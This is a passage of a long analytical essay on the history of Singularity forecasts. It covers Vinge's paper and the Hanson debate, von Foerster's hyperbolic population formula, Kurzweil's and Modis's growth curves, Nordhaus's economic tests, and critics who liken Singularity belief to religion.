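Vinge thought that in the second case parity might never come. As chips become more complex, designing them outgrows what people can do, and machines have to take over more of the work. If machines cannot do so, hardware performance levels off. He expected to see this in the early 2000s if there was to be no Singularity, and he thought the same would follow if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot think. People would have very powerful hardware and excellent signal processing, but nothing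 would ever wake up. It would seem like a golden age, but progress would end, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but the main reason was heat, and manufacturers went on putting more transistors on each chip, so the failure Vinge described did not occur on his schedule.

He also named signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, eventually causing true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He guessed that the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. People in other creative fields would run into the same wall as novelists. Unemployment is the most useful of these signs because statisticians measure it, but automation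 could eliminate many jobs without any machine designing a better machine.

In 1998 Vinge added a software-related reason the Singularity might not happen. Under what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, a software system's maximum effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness". He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on building large systems as deterministic engineering. He thought the Singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods and people began to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train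 on examples instead of writing line by line, fit the second description better. This counts in favour of his judgement about software but does not test the runaway.

### What the fiction does in the paper

Nine of the thirty numbered sources in the NASA version are works of fiction. They include stories and novels by Greg Bear, Larry Niven, Frank Herbert, Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and Michael Swanwick, a book that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pen name, and two of Vinge's own stories. The table divides the main passages into those that supply a premise or a reason and those that a reader could remove without losing a step in the argument.

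| Passage | Role | What Vinge cites there |
|---|---|---|
| Four routes to superhuman intelligence | Argument | Nothing |
| Hardware trend and the thirty years | Argument | Moravec |
| Faster simulation leads to a runaway | Argument | Nothing |
| Great changes within hours | Illustration | Bear, "Blood Music" |
| Growing awareness from the 1960s to the 1980s | Illustration | "Bookworm, Run!", Alfvén's *The End of Man?*, "Blood Music", the *Omni* column |
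| Writers' opaque wall | Illustration | Stapledon, *Star Maker* |
| A human-level mind running slowly on weak hardware | Illustration | "True Names" |
| Signs of failure | Argument | Penrose, Searle, Moravec, Stent, two papers on neurons |
| Laws against thinking machines | Illustration | Herbert, *Dune* |
| Competition defeats any ban | Argument | Nothing |
| Confinement and built-in rules fail | Argument | Drexler; Asimov's Laws, by name only |
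| Direct links between brain and computer as an old dream | Illustration | Anderson, "Kings Who Die"; "Bookworm, Run!" |
| A waking internet as a nightmare | Illustration | Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* |
| An immortal mind that repeats itself like a tape loop | Illustration | Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" |

Vinge uses all nine works of fiction as illustrations. "True Names" comes closest to the argument, because a slow mind on weak hardware would be an exception to the claim that hardware must first catch up with the brain. Vinge calls that possibility far-fetched and does not use it. He uses Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid fictional robots to harm people, as a familiar name for a proposal he rejects on other grounds.

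Vinge published a second version of the paper, also in 1993, that can be used to check this sorting. He removed Bear, *Dune*, Asimov, Niven and Swanwick from the main text and listed the stories only among other sources at the end. The twelve numbered references are all non-fiction. He kept the routes to superhuman intelligence, the hardware trend, the runaway, the argument from competition and the predicted window of dates.

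Critics can still object to where Vinge uses fiction. He offers only Bear's story to accompany the suggestion that everything might change within hours, and his own reasons in that passage support nothing more exact than "faster than before". When he asked what would happen a month or a day after the Singularity, he admitted that he had only analogies. The fiction in the NASA version therefore makes the idea vivid where the argument is weakest, and a reader may believe more strongly in a sudden break than Vinge's premises can justify.

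### The dispute over "unknowable"

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, hoping to hold everyone to a single version of it. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good and Stent as invitees, but neither was among the thirteen who sent comments. Vinge replied to the comments, and in September the discussion moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to transform human life through technology.

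Most of the objections concerned Vinge's claim that what follows the singularity is unknowable. Vinge had compared the gap between superhumans and people to that between people and goldfish. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly, whereas a creature with human-level thought could understand higher minds at least in general terms, if slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, who stopped thinking about what comes after the singularity and rebuked others for continuing. He asked Vinge to rebuke those who had stopped instead.

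Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Over the years, he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He thought a superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious part was no deeper than ours but who did vast amounts of work unconsciously. In the post *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording on 7 September and turned to the question of speed.

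Finney also challenged the comparison with animals. He conceded that insects understand nothing, but argued that their instincts contain a model of the world that works rather well for dealing with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which saves some of them from collectors, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered among humans. People might similarly predict a few aspects of superhuman behaviour that mattered to them, without following the thoughts behind it. The analogy shows that "unknowable" is too strong a word, though such predictions could still miss serious dangers, as a cockroach's instincts fail to anticipate pesticide.

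Broderick had taken up the phrase "prediction horizon", and Vinge agreed that this was part of what he meant. Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, argued that such a horizon always recedes because people grow cleverer as they approach it. He said that internet users were already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people. Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon" because he doubted that those who crossed would still be the same people. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely widened its view.

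Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the Singularity but was dissatisfied with Vinge's account of it. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted on 11 September, he said that Vinge's statements were correct but needed a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. When Hanson insisted on discussing Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky answered that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that his own question was about the Earth's Singularity. He also argued that anyone who agrees that the world will be unintelligible to us in a million years has accepted that such a change is possible and is only disputing when it will come. This is a fair point about possibility, but Vinge's forecast was interesting mostly because of its date.

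Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He was strongly drawn to Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, but noted that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

By 16 September Hanson had given up. As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept amounted to saying that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hanson thought Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but did not treat them as part of the concept and would not defend them. The complaint has some force. In his two-point summary from 1998, Vinge called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality" and said that the progress it brings would be harder to understand. He gave no timeframe there and did not mention runaway progress. He did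 rank the outcomes by likelihood, with a very sudden takeoff first and no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. But he listed "doesn't happen" together with "is not recognizable", and no observation could distinguish an unrecognisable Singularity from none.

Strict unknowability would also mean that no outcome after the singularity could count against the theory. If nothing can be predicted about the world after that event, then extinction, immortality and life continuing as usual are all equally compatible with the theory. Someone might try to refute the claim with a successful forecast, such as that superhuman machines will not send signals faster than light, but a defender could reply that the forecast missed everything important. Vinge himself could not consistently have used the strict claim, since he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would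 communicate at very high bandwidth and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

People can check the forecast of the event itself without understanding what a superhuman machine would go on to do. They can look at trends in hardware performance, at who designs the chips, and at whether any machine has surpassed the best human minds. If 2030 passes and none has, the window Vinge predicted was wrong.

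## Growth curves with dates attached, 1960–2021

Vinge picked the years 2005 to 2030 by judging how far computer hardware still had to go. Other authors fit an equation to past measurements, or extend a line on a chart, and read off the year in which something extraordinary happens. Readers can check such a date by comparing the curve with new measurements and by asking what justifies extending it beyond the existing data.

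### Why only some curves reach infinity

The equation that separates exponential from hyperbolic growth applies to a population as well as to a stock of knowledge. For any growing quantity x it is

dx/dt = k·x^a

where k is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate in proportion to size, k·x^(a−1).

In the exponential case, a is 1, so that rate is always k. The solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size, and x doubles every 0.693/k years.

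In the hyperbolic case a is greater than 1, so the rate rises with x. Collecting the x terms on one side and integrating gives

1/x^(a−1) = 1/x₀^(a−1) − (a−1)·k·t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after 1/[(a−1)·k·x₀^(a−1)] years. The left-hand side can be zero only if x is infinite. In the exponential case, 1/x also shrinks, but by the same proportion each year, so it never reaches zero.

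For example, let x start at 1 and k be 0.02, so that both curves initially grow 2 per cent a year. After 50 years the exponential curve has reached 2.7. With a equal to 2, the hyperbolic curve reaches 2 after 25 years, 5 after 40 years, 50 after 49 years and infinity at year 50. With a equal to 1.1, it takes 500 years to reach infinity. A small error in estimating a can therefore move the date by centuries, and it would be hard to distinguish 1.1 from 1 with a few decades of data.

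### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, applied hyperbolic growth to the human population in a *Science* article with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that crowding might speed growth among creatures able to communicate. They reasoned that people form coalitions against nature, so a larger population can protect itself better and has a greater excess of births over deaths per head, which makes *a* greater than 1.

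The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. They found

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. They gave a margin of error for each constant: 0.14 × 10^11 for the numerator, 5.5 years for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a = 2.01, so the growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people. The typical error across the data was about 7 per cent. The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, but with a margin of five and a half years either way, nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. It was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out.

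Subtracting 1960 from 2026.87 leaves 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives the formula's value for 1960, 2.79 billion people. The table compares this value and three later ones with rounded United Nations figures. *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026*, an article in the Czech magazine Dotyk, quotes a UN statement that the latest two billion people have been added since 1998. IBTimes UK gives the UN estimate for 2024.

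| Year | Formula, billions | United Nations, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | about 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | a little over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63.0 | 8.2 |

The growth rate shows the failure much earlier than the totals do. Under the formula, the yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it has to keep rising. It should have been about 1.6 per cent in 1963 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. According to IBTimes UK, the real rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963 and then declined. Population therefore stayed above the formula's projection for some thirty years, although growth had stopped accelerating within three years of publication. The mathematician Brad Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found population still ahead of schedule in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s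 predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. The two accounts differ little, because the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the real total.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Von Foerster and his colleagues correctly expected food production to keep up. But people had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and more families moved to cities. The formula depended on a larger population causing faster growth, and that feedback broke down.

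Critics spotted early that the curve also had to fail before its final date. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining, so by the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. The original paper noted that the curve, extended backwards, put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula's good fit over two thousand years was weak evidence that it held outside that period.

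"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made a conditional forecast that population would approach infinity if it grew as it had in the last two millennia. But the paper also expressed considerable confidence that the technology to support that growth would last at least three more generations. It recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The rate is now slightly below half that level, mostly without the worldwide control mechanism the paper envisioned.

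It is uncertain how seriously von Foerster meant all this. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes him as a trained magician who never stopped performing. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly after learning the letter was a joke. Whatever his intentions, his claim could be tested, because he published a formula, its constants and their margins of error, which anyone could check against census data. It was a scientific claim about a singularity, a word used in the article itself, and it proved false.

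The date has now passed without incident, as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported. The article calls the model exponential, a common mistake that obscures why the model produced a date. Three billion people growing by a steady 2 per cent a year from 1960 would number about 11 billion in 2026, which is still finite.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

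Unlike population, technological progress has no official count. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, tried to measure it with what he called the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay of that name, he argued that the rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the argument, and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept the earlier book's two main dates, 2029 and 2045.

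The best-supported chart in the 2005 book shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. It covers five kinds of machinery: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards because, he argued, a successful technology attracts more money, which pays for more innovation. He called the result double exponential growth, though it still never reaches infinity at a finite date.

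The chart measures the price of computing, in calculations per dollar. Any inference from that to progress in general is open to an objection that the neuroscientist David Linden raised about Kurzweil's account of the brain. Scanners and gene sequencers produce data at an exponential rate, but in Linden's view, understanding grows only linearly.

Kurzweil's other kind of chart covers all of history, and Fisher and Severini note that he extended the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. On logarithmic axes, the chart plots how long ago each milestone occurred and the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that milestones have been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

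The milestones came from other people's lists. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* recounts that Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, combined twelve sources with a list of his own, and that Kurzweil reproduced the result. In an appendix, Modis explains that most of the dates are averages of several events close together. Averaging hardly matters for ancient milestones, but it can greatly change the gaps between milestones that are only a few years apart.

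A straight line on this chart can also come from people's tendency to remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian lists events from 10 million, 1 million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so the points form a perfect line. A historian with the same habit in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in his own time. Read literally, the pattern is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in the year the historian made the list. The chart therefore cannot supply the date 2045, and it is weak evidence of acceleration unless the milestones are chosen by a rule that does not favour the recent past.

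Kurzweil instead based his dates on computing power. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by around 2020. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". His date of 2045 comes from a calculation that, by the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second. At that price, a year's spending of a trillion dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains, assuming a population of about ten billion.

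Going from 10^16 to 10^26 in 25 years requires a doubling every nine months. The date also depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He expected computers to overtake the combined capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he reserved the word "Singularity" for the point at which they would exceed it a billionfold. If he had chosen a millionfold, the date would have been about seven and a half years earlier on the same curve. An exponential curve has no special point, so anyone who uses one to date the Singularity has to choose a threshold and justify it.

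The popular presentation of the law makes it easy to confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess examines Kurzweil's claim that the achievements of the twentieth century would take only twenty years at the speed of the year 2000, and that the world would match them again in fourteen years, then again in seven. Bess argues that the reasoning soon becomes absurd if these intervals keep halving. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... adds up to 28 years, so infinitely many centuries' worth of progress would happen before 2028. But Kurzweil's own rule, a rate that doubles every decade, gives intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. The fourteen and seven years fit either rule fairly well. Bess's objection therefore refutes the hyperbolic reading but not the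 exponential one, though the exponential reading still requires a reason to expect the doubling to continue.

### Modis's objections

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticised an idea to which he had contributed data. He recalled that he had once thought he had discovered the subject, then found a growing "cult" around it and kept his distance. The BBC's science programme *Horizon* later judged his publications too speculative.

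Modis judged the book to be among the most serious works on the subject, but thought it lacked scientific rigour. He accused Kurzweil and his followers of practising a "para-science" that neglects natural laws, precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. Von Foerster's team gave the date it predicted in 1960 a margin of five and a half years, whereas Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a chain of estimates, including one for the power of the brain, any of which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

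Modis's main objection concerns the shape of the curve. Nothing in nature, he argued, follows a pure exponential for long. Real growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply, slows and flattens out near a ceiling. The standard equation is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M)

where r is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. When x is 1 per cent of M, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of r, so even good data would probably look exponential. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" at which an exponential curve begins to shoot up. Modis answered that if the process follows an S-curve, the quantity has only about another hundredfold to go from there. An exponential has no knee in any case. Anyone who redraws it with a vertical scale a thousand times as large will see the apparent bend move about ten doublings later.

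Kurzweil had already agreed in the book that each technology follows an S-curve, but he said that the pressure to find a replacement grows as one levels off. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and faster, transistors took over. In his view, overall progress is a series of S-curves that together keep growing exponentially. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, accepted that S-curves follow one another, a pattern he had studied himself, but argued that periods of slow growth separate them. He predicted that no runaway exponential trend would last until the middle of the century.

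The history of computing so far favours Kurzweil on this point, because long-run growth continued through several changes of machinery, but it does not show that the next replacement will always arrive in time. Modis's alternative also has weaknesses. He applied an S-curve to his milestones and estimated that the pace of change had peaked around 1990, so milestones should have become rarer since then. Checking this requires deciding which events after 1990 count as milestones, and a believer in the Singularity would probably choose more of them than Modis would. Fitting an S-curve also does not locate the ceiling while growth is still far below it. Data from the early part of a curve therefore cannot establish that growth is about to end, just as Modis showed that they cannot establish endless growth.

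### Nordhaus looks for the break in the economy

The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus drew on national accounts for *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He used "Singularity" to mean economic growth that rises without limit as improvements in information technology spread through the economy. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) warned economists that his account of AI was "likely to resemble science fiction", then worked out what it would imply for prices, wages and investment.

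Economists already had models of hyperbolic growth, in which output funds research and research raises output. If doubling the resources for research more than doubles the yearly growth in knowledge, growth rates go to infinity. Nordhaus reported that few took this seriously, because productivity had not been accelerating and the models left out diminishing returns to research. He proposed a mechanism based on substitution instead.

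Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Nordhaus wrote that consumers may love their iPhones but cannot eat what appears on the screen. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth even when computing is cheap, and further improvement in computers eventually makes no difference. If it is above 1 in production, firms can keep shifting towards the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates.

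Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, describes a typical simulation, with constant labour, capital that becomes 10 per cent more effective every year, and an elasticity of 1.25. With these values the standard production formula is

Y = [c·(A·K)^0.2 + (1−c)·L^0.2]^5

where Y is output, K is capital, A is its effectiveness, L is labour and c is a constant between 0 and 1. As A·K grows, the labour term matters less and less, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital approaches 100 per cent. This takes a long time. The ratio of capital income to labour income rises only with the fifth root of A·K/L. To go from a third of income to nine-tenths, that ratio must rise eighteenfold, so A·K/L must rise by a factor of 18^5, or about 1.9 million. If only A grew, that would take about 150 years. Growth in the capital stock shortens the wait, but even this optimistic model allows many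 decades of unremarkable figures before the acceleration becomes dramatic.

Nordhaus first tested the demand side. Suppose the price of a product falls by 10 per cent. If people buy 20 per cent more of it, they spend 8 per cent more in total, and the fast-improving industry takes a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 5 per cent more, they spend 5.5 per cent less, and slow-improving industries come to dominate. He found the second pattern overall in American data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Even strong substitution by consumers could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest industry, so growth without limit would have to come from production.

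Nordhaus derived six predictions for production figures as a Singularity approaches, which *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises. Productivity growth should speed up, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent, and it was rising, though slowly. The others concern the cost of capital goods, the size of the capital stock relative to output, the share of information technology within that stock, and wages. Hanson reports that four of the six trends moved in the opposite direction to the predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, which the summary takes to mean not before 2100.

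The evidence is older than its 2021 publication date suggests. The spending figures end in 2012, the series for the cost of computing ends in 2014, and all of the data predate AI systems that write and program well. Nordhaus took the fastest supercomputer of 2016, at 93 × 10^15 operations per second, and expected machines to reach 10^18, his figure for the human brain, by 2017. At the growth rate he quoted, 82 per cent a year, they would have needed until about 2020, and the first publicly ranked machine to pass the mark did so in 2022. His estimates of substitution are also dated, though less obviously, because they describe how far computers could replace other things in an economy where computers could do little of what office workers do.

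Nordhaus thought more capable machines would change the results of his tests. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, had predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not accelerate greatly. Nordhaus thought it unlikely that both predictions would come true. If he is right, his tests were evidence that a Singularity had not begun by the mid-2010s, but only weak evidence about what would follow from machines that could replace most workers. He hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard, and economists can repeat them with later figures.

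### Predictions that can fail

Kurzweil's dates are much easier to refute than his definition of the Singularity. Kurzweil (2006) described it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. He gave no threshold for "so fast", and someone could argue that the steam engine met the description. But for two decades he has kept to 2029 for a machine that passes as human and 2045 for the Singularity. He also has a $20,000 bet on the 2029 forecast with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Losing the bet would publicly refute that forecast, but winning it would leave 2045 an open question, since a machine can pass as human without speeding up technological change.

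The same article objects that when neuroscientists called the timetable unrealistic, Kurzweil answered that accelerating technology would remove the obstacles. That reply assumes what the neuroscientists doubted. A forecaster can use it to dismiss any present difficulty until the date arrives.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book's arguments from exponential growth. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) replies that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but seeing past the edge is difficult, and not to a point of infinity. This is consistent with his mathematics, because his curves contain no infinity, but it also means that no equation fixes the date, and "difficult to see past" is a matter of degree. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a conversation between Kurzweil and the philosopher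 Max More, goes further and discusses a "surge", in which progress accelerates, perhaps less than some projections suggest, and transforms human life rapidly but without a break. That description is broad enough to fit almost any century with a good deal of invention.

Nordhaus's tests have a related problem, although he stated in advance what he was looking for. Someone who expects a very sudden takeoff can reply that productivity and wages will look ordinary until the year it starts, so no economic statistic from before then could count against the forecast. To make the forecast testable, they would have to say how large the jump in growth will be and how many years it can take to appear after the first machine with human-level abilities.

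## The comparison with religion, 1998–2021

Critics who call the Singularity a religion are using "myth" in its second sense, a story of salvation or doom. Some mean only that believers write and feel like people awaiting the end of the world. Others also mean that believers lack adequate evidence. Critics can support the first charge by reading and interviewing believers, but they have to examine the believers' arguments to support the second.

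### A joke among science-fiction writers

Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, when Christ will carry believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase "Rapture of the nerds" compares this with the hope that clever machines will lift computer enthusiasts into a better existence. The earliest use readers have traced is in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, gives the wording as "the Rapture for nerds". In The WELL's online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a reader who half remembered the phrase asked about it, and another replied that MacLeod had used it "approximately". The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled a joint book "The Rapture of the Nerds", and in a note to a story in The Infinite Matrix they admitted having "nicked" the phrase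 from MacLeod.

The business magazine Red Herring reported in 1999 that the Extropians, enthusiasts on whose email list Hanson and Vinge had argued, jokingly called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". People who wrote about the Singularity or hoped for it therefore knew the comparison before scholars of religion took it up. In MacLeod's novel, minds running on computers have outgrown humanity and settled on Jupiter. His joke is about people who longed for such a thing, and does not imply that it is impossible.

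Doctorow also raised the question seriously in *Thought Experiments*, an interview with Kurzweil for the magazine *Asimov's*. He admitted that he could not tell whether the Singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system.

### Engineers take sides in 2008

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, devoted a special report to the singularity. The lead essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, used the religious image in its title, but most of the contributors it introduces wrote about technology or economics. Sally Adee reported on a project to map the human brain in enough detail to re-create it. Hanson described a future economy. A nanotechnologist, a philosopher and a semiconductor researcher each explained where they found the enthusiasts short-sighted. Vinge's contribution came last.

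The science writer John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, an understandable longing for transcendence that distracted engineers from problems such as poverty and climate change. He argued that researchers could hardly predict when anyone would copy a mind into a computer, because they did not know the "neural code", the rules by which electrical activity in the brain becomes perception and thought. This is a strong objection to early dates for copying minds, but a much weaker one to machines built in other ways, such as the language models of the 2020s, which engineers developed without knowing the neural code.

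The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes a short statement by the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and he listed the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars that he had heard about as a child and never saw. Critics often cite Pinker alongside Horgan, but he doesn't mention religion in this passage. His list includes only failures. Moon landings and video calls were also common in futuristic stories, so a fair test of such forecasts would have to count the successes too.

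### Apocalypse in the robotics laboratory

Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, developed the comparison into an academic argument in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a new heavenly one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil. These authors find bodily life frustrating and look forward to a virtual world in which minds no longer depend on biological bodies. In his account, they differ from their religious predecessors by claiming the authority of science.

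His book of the same title followed in 2010. According to OUP Canada's *Apocalyptic AI*, he drew on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online world whose users act through avatars they design. He has also been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness. He told AI and Faith that he combined ethnographic fieldwork with methods from the study of science and of science fiction. Interviews are useful because popular books alone cannot show whether anyone in the laboratories shares their authors' hopes.

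The book also compares the order of events. In one Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly expect technology to make the Earth a paradise before biological life is replaced by something else. The shared sequence is a more specific similarity than a general hope for a better world, though two-stage sequences are common in stories about the future.

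Geraci also argued that apocalyptic ideas had spread from fiction into professional writing and government policy, and had helped win money and publicity for Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. His publisher adds that they influenced the National Science Foundation, the American research funding agency, to prioritise robotics and AI. Such influence is hard to establish. Apocalyptic language in an official report may show that its writers liked the idea, but the agency could have funded the same research for industrial or military reasons.

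The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with the popular evangelical author Hal Lindsey. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey suggested that the end times might come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both writers gave ordinary readers a timetable and taught them to see current events as signs that it was on track. But Lindsey based his timetable on scripture, while Kurzweil based his on measurements of computing power, which readers can check even if they share none of his hopes.

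### Immortality as software

Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* includes two essays that use philosophical argument to address the claim that belief in the Singularity is religious. In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, examined the promise that scanners will record a brain in enough detail for a computer to run the person's mind, perhaps for ever. She attributed this promise to Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler, and called their outlook "techno-supernaturalism", a fusion of science and religion.

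Her evidence is a set of paired quotations. The medieval rabbi Maimonides described the world to come as made up of souls without bodies, and Kurzweil expects software people to live on the Web and project bodies when they want them. St Anselm could not look directly at the light in which God dwells, and Kurzweil thinks it is better to squint at the Singularity, as at the sun. Maimonides held that nobody on Earth can comprehend the bliss of the soul, and Bostrom, in a letter written as if from a future utopia, says its joy is beyond fathoming. Proudfoot objected that a promise nobody can understand has little content. Some of these pairs show only a shared taste for grand language. Tipler went further, claiming that St Paul's promise of a "spiritual body" was a completely accurate description of the simulated body that software people would have.

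Proudfoot then examined the idea of a person that the promise depends on. On this view a person is a pattern of information, so whoever has Anna's pattern is Anna. If a computer makes two copies of Anna after her death, each copy is Anna, so the two must be the same person, even though they are in different places and may be thinking different things. A defender could say instead that Anna "survives as" the copies without being identical to either, but then Anna herself has not escaped death. Improving the software raises a similar problem. If Anna is exactly her pattern, adding a new skill replaces her with someone else, so a software person could avoid death only by never changing.

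Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, even if someone then destroyed the original. Proudfoot argued that this contradicts the pattern theory, which Kurzweil nevertheless kept as his "personal philosophy". She considered this a kind of faith, in Voltaire's sense of believing what one's own understanding finds false. She drew on terror management theory to explain the motive, in which psychologists propose that people ease their fear of death by believing in immortality and powerful protectors.

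The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose reply Eden and colleagues printed after the essay, agreed that the technological afterlife was directly inspired by the religious one. But he dismissed the puzzles about identity as "analytic nitpicking". He argued that continuity makes someone the same person, even though almost everything about them changes between birth and old age. On this view, gradually replacing parts of the body with electronics might preserve a person even if a copy made decades after death would not.

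This dispute is about the survival of human minds in software. Proudfoot wrote in a note that her account of the motive does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis. Machines could keep designing better machines even if no human mind ever survived in a machine.

### A charge of faith against Good's argument

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello aimed at the machines. In "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", they compared it with belief in events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. They took the Singularity to mean the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They allowed three standards for believing in an event of this kind:

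- Rationalism requires a formally valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or the beings involved, perhaps with a valid argument to extend it.
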